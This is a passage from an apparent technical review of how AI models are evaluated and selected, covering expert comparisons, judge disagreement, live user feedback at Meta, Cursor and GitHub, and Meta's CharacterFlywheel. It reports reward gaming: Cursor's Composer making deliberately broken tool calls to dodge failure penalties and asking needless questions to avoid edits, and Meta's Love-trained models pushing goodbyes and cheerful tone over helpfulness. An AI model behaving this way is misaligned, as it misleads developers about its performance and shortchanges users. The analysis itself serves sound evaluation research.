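Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores and took less than half the time. Pooling helped comparisons so much because a majority can be right much more often than each lawyer is. About 17 lawyers judged each pairing of quality levels within a task, and if each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also produces a stable average, but only of what the criteria measure. If the criteria don't capture the difference between two answers, more lawyers won't help. When Yang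 and colleagues compared answers from different quality levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

The study can't show whether rubric scores or comparisons are more reliable, in the sense of two lawyers giving the same verdict on the same material. Each answer had 50 versions, so lawyers rarely saw the same one. Their rubric scores overlapped 206 times and showed moderate agreement (0.442), but their comparisons overlapped only three times. Yang and colleagues instead checked how often a lawyer preferred the same quality level as most of the others on that task, which was 66.2% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.442, which measures agreement on the same version of an answer.

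A more serious problem is that the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers made 300 comparisons. The preference for excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the original lead was associated with length, and the excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length. That is not far above the rubric's 54.2%, although the follow-up did not test rubric scoring. Some of the extra length may have been useful analysis, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong to reward it.

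Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, which seems more likely than that their extra experience made them worse at judging legal work.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that JudgmentBench's prompts raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to record those differences. *SoK* also points out that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that an expert-written rubric can fail to separate better answers from worse ones, but weaker evidence that comparisons are generally better than rubrics.

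Comparisons are better for deciding which of two models to prefer, provided the developer checks whether answer length explains the result. A rubric is necessary when an answer must meet an absolute standard, such as mentioning every filing deadline, because the better of two answers may still fall short. Experts could also compare two answers and give a reason for each criterion, but *SoK* lists this combination as untested.

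### Is disagreement noise or information?

The usual practice is to average out disagreement among judges. This makes sense if they are all trying to measure the same thing and their errors are random.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing strict doctors with lenient ones would change little. Physician and criterion together left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer prompts should therefore help only a little, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

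The 2.4% measures only differences in how strict the physicians were overall. A doctor who is strict about drug doses but relaxed about referrals would add to the unexplained 81.8%. The physicians may therefore still have applied different standards to particular issues.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts, even though the psychiatrists had trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes. Their agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about responses involving suicide and self-harm than about those involving ADHD.

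Interviews explained much of the pattern. One psychiatrist cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural context. The third gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for how well the AI made its limits clear, because those responses did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The psychiatrists disagreed because they had different views about what an AI should do, not because they were careless, and an average of their scores would represent none of those views.

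Three people can show that such conflicts exist but not how common they are. Using scores probably also made the disagreement look larger, because a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one may score answers differently but still prefer the same answer out of two. Asking them to compare answers instead would remove the differences in strictness but not the disagreement about which qualities matter.

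Experts may also find their standards hard to put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts had given business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Adding an expert's own written criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts apply different but reasonable standards and can state them only in part. The results fit that conclusion, although a small model's failure to use the criteria is indirect evidence about the experts who wrote them.

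When the same experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the number of repeated cases may have been very small. But the test takes little effort, and a developer can use it to find out why judges disagree. If judges often reverse their own verdicts when they see the same pair again, much of the disagreement is noise. If they stick to their verdicts and still contradict one another, they probably have different standards.

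Annotators in MultiPref seem to disagree more because of taste than because of mistakes in the answers. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and found that preferences about the amount of detail played a part in 38% of them, unclear prompts in 20% and errors in the answers in 14%.

Averaging experts' judgments is a reasonable way to choose between two models on typical quality, because the developer can release only one. But when experts have different standards, the average depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of a profession prefers cautious answers and 40% prefers direct ones, a larger panel will estimate that split more precisely but won't show which side is right. The developer should therefore choose the mix of experts deliberately, before seeing the results.

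For training, it is better to keep the individual verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as decisively when people had disagreed about a pair as when they had agreed. They then trained a reward model to predict both the average opinion and how much opinions vary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.615 at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, while a standard model scored 0.458. The two models predicted individual preferences equally well. A developer could use the new kind of model to find divisive pairs and give them less weight in training.

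Averaging expert scores is most dangerous when the scores decide whether a model is safe to release. If two psychiatrists give a reply 5 out of 5 for safety and a third gives it 1, the average is still 3.7, even though one expert thinks the reply could seriously harm someone. It is safer to review any reply that at least one expert considers dangerous, but this raises more false alarms. If three experts each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies, independently of one another, about 14% of harmless replies will get at least one flag. A single flag should therefore lead to a closer look before it blocks a release.

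Some disagreements among judges are about policy, such as whether an AI must always remind a distressed user that it is not a professional. The developer has to settle these questions and write the answers into the judges' instructions. Otherwise the answers will depend on which experts happened to be available.

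## Can live user feedback choose models instead?

A developer who relies on live feedback does not have to assemble a panel, because the product's users do the judging. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, so a model trained on their choices learns what the researchers thought people wanted. Users bring their own goals and values, and the developer ultimately wants to be useful to them.

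Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, give a more practical argument in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They point out that a developer can simulate the computer a coding model works on much more easily than it can simulate the person directing the model. Live use supplies real tasks and real people, far more of them than any developer could hire.

Users also notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about or corrected, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A judge model decided whether each problem was resolved, but it agreed only weakly with human checkers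 on these cases. It agreed well with them in a second test, in which the researchers planted the errors and simulated the complaints. In that test, the share rose from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

### What each signal measures

A complaint helps to repair one answer. To choose between models, the developer needs a signal that it can count for each of them.

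| Signal | What the developer records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction, such as a heart or thumbs-up | The user cared enough to click | Friendly tone; the end of a conversation |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user picked | Careless clicking |
| Accepted or kept edit | Whether the suggestion stayed in the file | Length; how the editor displays it |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | A complaint, correction or repeated request | Unhappy users who say nothing |
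| Retention | Whether the user came back | Habit, price and rival products |

Missing feedback is hard to interpret because a user who did not click the heart may still have liked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as a central problem. Developers can look for dissatisfaction in what users write next, but it is hard to detect. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on messages from users who had separately reported whether they were dissatisfied. Users were dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases, which is also what guessing would score on the measure used, and the best detectors scored up to 15 points higher. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants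 as they read answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, which is still not very good, and gaze tracking requires access to the user's webcam.

Signals from live use also measure the whole product. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested the same new model against the same existing system. Users dismissed 12% more suggestions when only the model changed, but 10% fewer when the team also changed how the editor displayed and repeated suggestions. A developer who saw only the second result could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the editor changes.

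Even kept edits are hard to interpret. Gong and colleagues count the accepted characters that a user has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. Longer suggestions can raise this count even if users keep the same fraction of what they accept.

### Predicting reactions before release

Han and colleagues at Meta mainly used the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team chose it partly because it predicted retention. New users whose first-day feedback measure had a ten-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjusting for first-day activity. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%.

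That link is weak support for using Love reactions to choose models, because it may only reflect that people who already like the chatbot both click Love and return. Even if Love reactions caused people to return, Meta's largest gain, from an overall rate of 0.10% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02% on the same scale.

Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict reactions, using a million conversations, of which 100,000 had received a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the first higher 85% of the time. They then had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions during live A/B tests.

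Ten points leave considerable uncertainty about a correlation. The standard method applies the transformation

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which turns 0.95 into 1.83, with a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3), or 0.38. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.09 to 2.57, which corresponds to correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. At 0.99 the offline score would explain 98% of the variation in live reactions, and at 0.80 it would explain 64%. This calculation also treats the ten versions as independent, although successive versions of a chatbot usually have a lot in common.

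Han and colleagues propose using the score as a release gate, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They warn that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and they found that it distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers. Meta had not directly optimised any of the ten versions for Love reactions, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the score would work once developers started training models to raise it.

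Simulations in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) give a rough idea of how many past launches such a gate needs. Schultzberg fitted release rules meant to limit useless or harmful changes to 5% of those approved. With 100 past launches to learn from, 20% of the fitted rules exceeded that limit, and with 400 launches 6% did. The simulations assumed a correlation of about 0.77, so a developer with a true correlation of 0.95 could manage with fewer launches, but ten is very few. Schultzberg also notes that a developer who stops running live tests on approved changes can no longer see whether the score still predicts anything. Continuing to test a random sample of those changes solves this problem.

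A classifier of this kind failed badly in a larger test at Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained one to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then compared its scores with engagement over seven days in live experiments. In the first batch of experiments after they had fixed their method, the classifier picked the wrong model in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability tiers. In the next batch of 113 comparisons, it picked the wrong model 31 times, always when the models came from different tiers.

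The team's full method, which combined the classifier's score with three other features, never predicted the wrong direction in either batch. But the correction came from one of those features, which recorded whether the candidate was from a higher or lower tier than the current model. Among the 78 later comparisons between models of the same tier, the full method correctly identified 25 live differences, while the classifier alone identified 23. Li and colleagues use the method to decide which candidates to test first and still rely on live experiments for launches.

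At GitHub, Gong and colleagues compared offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidates. None of the correlations they displayed was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of correlations tested. They analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten candidates in each, so they could have missed a moderately strong relationship. Still, their results show that a developer cannot assume Meta's correlation of 0.95 will carry over to another product or signal.

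### Training a model to earn hearts

Han and colleagues also used the classifier as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying only the weight for predicted Love reactions. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
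| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous given these figures. They report the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a percentage change in a reward score means little because the zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.25 between two answers implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. If that gap is typical, the aggressive version was noticeably worse by the annotators' standards.

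The Love-trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also tried to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react to a friendly farewell. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

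The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, total reactions would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the general change in tone. That change is harder to classify as gaming because some users may have preferred it, though the number of hearts doesn't measure whether they also got better help.

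Other developers have had mixed experiences with this kind of training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta tried many user signals in a later project and kept only two, which it used to select training data.

### How much traffic does a rare reaction need?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in the Love rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as in an expert comparison, the number of responses needed from each model is

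n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. Setting p₁ to 0.0010 and p₂ to 0.0011 gives 7.84 × 0.0021 / 0.00000001, or about 1.6 million responses per model. A product that produces 100,000 responses a day, split evenly between the two models, would need about a month.

The number is so large because very few responses get a heart. Each heart counts as a vote for the model that earned it. If the new model earns 11 hearts for every 10 that the old one earns, it wins 52.4% of the votes. Under the formula for expert comparisons, detecting that win rate takes about 3,500 votes. At one heart per thousand responses, collecting them takes more than three million responses from the two models together.

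Meta's calculations for its experiment used a million prompts per version, which was too few to detect a 10% rise reliably. The moderate version showed a 9.7% rise, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to about 19%. The aggressive version showed a much clearer rise of 28%, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to models but treated every prompt as independent, although some people click hearts far more often than others. If each user sent ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of just 0.02, the variance would be 18% larger, and the 9.7% rise would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

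More common signals need much less traffic. A rise from 20% to 22% is the same relative improvement, but detecting it takes only about 6,500 independent responses per model. Counts of events per user can still be noisy, because some people use a product much more than others. In their final experiment, Gong and colleagues measured a 4.4% rise in accepted suggestions per user with a margin of error of 7.4 points, so they could not tell whether acceptances had risen or fallen.

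### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor has a common signal and a great deal of traffic. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the authors explain how they turned acceptances into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

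0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes gives a rise of only about 1% in the total number of accepted suggestions, so the gain came from interrupting programmers less.

By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. The company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version offline for significant regressions, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The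 cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor trains its model online, using live user feedback. Speed matters because the method works best when the feedback is on outputs from the model that Cursor is about to update. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make them more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or confidence intervals. The faster responses also make the other two results harder to interpret, since people may complain less when they wait less.

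### Do real users expose gaming sooner?

Composer learned two ways to game its reward. One of them involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

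Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking needless questions. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

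Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes gaming harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, which alerts developers to each attempt to cheat. This is plausible for behaviour that gets in people's way. For example, a simulated user might answer pointless questions indefinitely, but a real programmer would lose patience.

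But Cursor's two examples support the argument less than they seem to. The broken tool calls probably annoyed programmers, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect the reward. In the other case, staff caught the problem by watching the rate of edits, which a developer could also do in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues do not compare how long the same fault would have lasted in each setting.

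Users are even less likely to expose reward gaming that they enjoy. In Meta's live test, the version with the most obvious habit of saying goodbye also earned the most Love reactions, so a developer who looked only at those reactions would have chosen it. Han and colleagues found the habit by reading responses and counting words.

Live metrics can also miss ordinary faults. Gong and colleagues' internal testers found that an early Copilot model often wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. Neither the live experiments nor the offline benchmarks then available had revealed the problem. The team then built a test of 19 cases from failures its own people had noticed, and used it to screen later versions before any user saw them.

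### Users who choose without reading

Side-by-side choices avoid some of these problems because the user compares two answers to the same request. The difficulty is that nobody pays users to read both answers carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how attentive each user is. If attentive users prefer model A's answers a fraction μ of the time, they assume that a given user will choose A with probability

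½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges properly. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time and a user with an η of 0.2 chooses it 56% of the time.

Inattention makes models look more similar than they are. If average attentiveness is 0.5, a true win rate of 55% shows up as 52.5%, and the developer needs about 3,100 choices to detect the difference, compared with 780 from attentive judges.

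The developer estimates η by showing users answers from two models of clearly different quality and recording how often each user picks the better model. Cai and Li's algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It uses that guess and each user's choices to estimate the user's attentiveness, then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The developer can then discard the choices of users who seem inattentive.

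A developer can't separate a user's attentiveness from the quality of the models using choices alone. If a user picks A 60% of the time, μ could be 0.6 and the user fully attentive, or μ could be 1 and the user mostly guessing. The method for checking users therefore needs a small amount of expert data to estimate μ. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. Fifty labels would leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the developer would need more if the two models were close in quality.

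In experiments with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, Cai and Li kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. The model's win rate against the original was 1 to 6 points higher than without the filter. Filtering gave no improvement when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then chose each side equally often. This limits its use for release decisions, which often compare models of nearly equal quality. A developer could estimate users' attentiveness from earlier comparisons between unequal models and apply those estimates to a close comparison, if users stay about as attentive from one task to the next.

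These experiments used a reward model to simulate attentive users, so those users all had the same preferences, unlike real users. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would discard their choices. With real users, the developer would need to check whether the people it removed were careless or just had different preferences.

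## What happened when one company used both sources over fifteen model versions?

Meta used both paid annotators and live users on one product, AI Studio, where a model plays characters that users invent. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the results for 15 successive versions of the model, from March 2024 to March 2025. Meta launched AI Studio in the United States on July 29, 2024, so that people could create characters and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp (Meta, 2024). In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, though existing ones still work.

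The annotators had training in the task but were not specialists in a field such as psychology. Their main job was to pick the more engaging of two replies, which may not be more accurate or better for the user.

### How the loop worked

After each release, Meta collected conversations from users and internal testers. It filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix so that, for example, no character accounted for more than 3% of the sample and at least 10% of the sample was opening exchanges.

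Annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and ranked the replies. Some worked from stored conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves. Annotators also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta filtered the preference pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that reward models would not learn to prefer one style.

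Meta trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The pairwise model compares two replies and selects the better one. Meta used both models to compare candidate versions with earlier ones.

The chat model started as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Meta first trained it to imitate good replies, many of them selected by generating several replies to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Meta then used preference pairs to make small fixes, and finally applied reinforcement learning to newly generated replies. Candidates that passed offline evaluation went into a seven-day A/B test, which typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one.

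### What Meta counted as engagement

The A/B tests measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of test days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead because the new model may change who is active. Suppose 100 users send 10 messages each, and a better model draws in 10 more users who send two each. The average falls to 9.3, although nobody sends fewer messages than before.

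Neither number measures whether the product benefited its users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar product from another company, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The associations were small, and the follow-up survey measured engagement and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to chat more. Still, a developer can't assume that users benefit more when engagement rises.

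### Seven versions before launch

Before the public launch, Meta relied mostly on offline comparisons.

| Version | Annotators preferred it to GPT-4o | Annotators preferred it to the previous version | Reward model preferred it to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| V3 | 37.4% | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| V4 | 39.6% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| V5 | 44.1% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| V6 | 44.5% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
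| V7 | 46.2% | 52.5% | 56.5% |

The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7, so annotators still slightly preferred GPT-4o to the model Meta launched. The differences between versions were tiny. Telling a 50.2% win rate from 50% takes nearly half a million comparisons, according to the formula for expert comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* does not state how many comparisons the annotators made.

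The small steps seem to add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the five steps from V2 to V7 imply that V7 would beat V2 56.4% of the time. The two versions' results against GPT-4o imply 57.8%. Because these figures come from different comparisons, their rough agreement is better evidence of progress than any single step.

The reward model's win rates averaged 56.3%, against 51.3% for the annotators. This gap could arise even if the reward model were accurate, because it always picks the reply with the higher score, however narrow the difference, whereas people often disagree about close pairs. If a new version had the better reply on 56% of prompts and each annotator recognised the better reply 60% of the time, annotators would prefer the new version only 51.2% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't apply the same threshold to both kinds of win rate.

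Meta also ran small A/B tests of V2, V3 and V4, each against the version before it. Breadth rose by 0.84%, 0.40% and 0.62%, and depth by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%. Three of the six 95% intervals included zero. The three breadth gains add up to about 1.9%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points if the tests were independent, so breadth probably did improve. The tests were too small to show whether the annotators or the reward model better predicted live engagement.

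### Eight versions in live use

The table shows the versions after launch, with rounded 95% margins of error on the live results. The win rates come from the pointwise reward model.

| Version | Win rate, "internal" | Win rate, "user" | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| V10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
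| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but its appendix supports only six. V8 improved only depth, and by less than the margin of error. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) made statistically clear gains on both measures, which is still a good record.

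Part of the improvement came from images rather than better replies. V9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, the same as V9's entire gain. V10 let the model decide when to send an image, which the team calls the main cause of that version's improvement.

Multiplied together, the eight changes give an increase of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, if each version was tested against the one before it and every gain lasted. A seven-day test can't establish that the gains lasted, because some users may just have been trying something new. The team says that model updates do not fully account for the growth in engagement over the period.

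Training for engagement also seems to have made the model worse at math and programming. V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The drop would matter for a general assistant, though perhaps not much for a character that gives cooking tips.

### What went wrong with version 12?

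V12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on the "user" measure but brought no improvement in live use. The interval for depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the evidence that V12 failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Meta attributes the result to over-optimisation, with reinforcement learning pushing the model towards replies on which the reward model's scores were no longer reliable.

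The other win rate fell to 43.7%, but its meaning depends on what "internal" and "user" refer to. The main text describes results on two kinds of traffic, which suggests two sets of test prompts, while the chart's caption describes reward models trained on two kinds of traffic. The words more likely refer to test prompts, because Meta calculates a win rate by giving both chat models the same prompts, and its list of other metrics uses the two words as names for prompt sets.

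If so, a single reward model rated V12's replies better than V11's in users' conversations but worse in internal testers' conversations. Training on more varied prompts might help the apparent improvement carry over from one to the other. If the caption is right, two reward models disagreed about which version was better, and Meta needed new human judgments to find out which to trust.

A gap between two reward models is also an incomplete warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, then for J judges

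variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, so judges can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Adding judges does not reduce c either. Afrin and Shihab prove that this error can't be detected from the scores alone without further assumptions, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a live test.

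This seems to have happened with V12. On user prompts, the pairwise reward model preferred V12 to its predecessor 66.8% of the time, close to the pointwise model's 70.7%. Both indicated a large improvement that did not appear in live use. For V14, a clear success, the two reward models gave 64.0% and 68.1%, almost the same gap between them. V12's low "internal" win rate distinguished it before its A/B test.

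The team also mentions a sharp rise in emojis in V11 and V12, but its appendix does not support this. It shows that 16.7% of V12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% of V10's.

### Is a 65% limit a good rule?

After V12, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. An upper limit is unusual for a release gate, but it makes sense if very high win rates indicate over-optimisation.

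Meta's results give little support for this particular limit. The team writes that V13, V14 and V15 all stayed within it, but V14 reached 68.1% on the "user" measure and produced the largest rise in breadth of any version. V11 reached 66.5% before the rule existed and raised depth by 18.2%. If Meta had applied the rule strictly to that measure, it would have blocked two of its best versions to stop one that did little harm. The three versions above 65% raised breadth by 4.4% on average, compared with 1.2% for the five below.

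Elsewhere, *CharacterFlywheel* gives the limit as 70%, which separates V12 from the other seven versions. Any limit between 68.1% and 70.7% would do the same, as would a rule against an "internal" rate more than 15 points below the "user" rate. It is easy to find a rule that fits when there is only one failure to explain.

Across the eight versions, the "user" win rate and the change in breadth correlated at 0.50 (95% interval about −0.3 to 0.9), well below the 0.95 from Meta's Love-reaction study. This gap is a reason to be cautious about using the same score both to train a model and to approve it.

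It would be more sensible to investigate when the win rate is very high or the two rates are far apart. People could compare a few hundred replies from the new and old versions before the A/B test. After launch, Meta stopped using annotators for such comparisons, or at least reports none from V8 onwards, so it had no human win rate to check against V12's 70.7%.

### How fast preference data went out of date

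Meta added a new batch of preference pairs every four to six weeks and retrained its reward models. It then tested each reward model on every batch, measuring how often the model picked the reply that annotators had preferred. Random guessing would score 0.5. The results below are for pairs from stored conversations.

| Reward model's latest data (2024) | September 23 pairs | October 18 pairs | November 18 pairs | December 29 pairs |
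|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on pairs that were only 25 days newer. On pairs from annotators' own chats with the characters, its accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.503, barely better than guessing.

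But the September model was about as accurate on December's pairs as on October's, so the data did not gradually become outdated. Each new batch seems to have contained something that earlier batches lacked.

A likely cause is that the chat model had changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem of a reward model learning from one model's outputs and then scoring outputs from a model that training has changed. It proposes retraining the reward model on the old pairs as the model trains, giving more weight to outputs the current model is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chat tasks without new labels. However, the method requires knowing how likely the original model was to produce each output, and it can't help much with replies unlike any in the old data.

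People's preferences can change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on individual participants' answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. For the participants in that analysis, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. This probably wasn't the main problem at Meta, because the December reward model fitted all four batches about equally well. If annotators had started to prefer what they used to reject, it would have been hard to fit one set of scores to both the old pairs and the new ones. Meta also kept its annotation guidelines largely the same, which must have helped keep annotators' choices consistent.

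Regular retraining may bring diminishing returns. In simulations with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less over-optimisation with each round, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. Meta was still making large gains at V13 and V14. But its product, users and model kept changing, so there was something new to learn in each round, unlike in the simulations.
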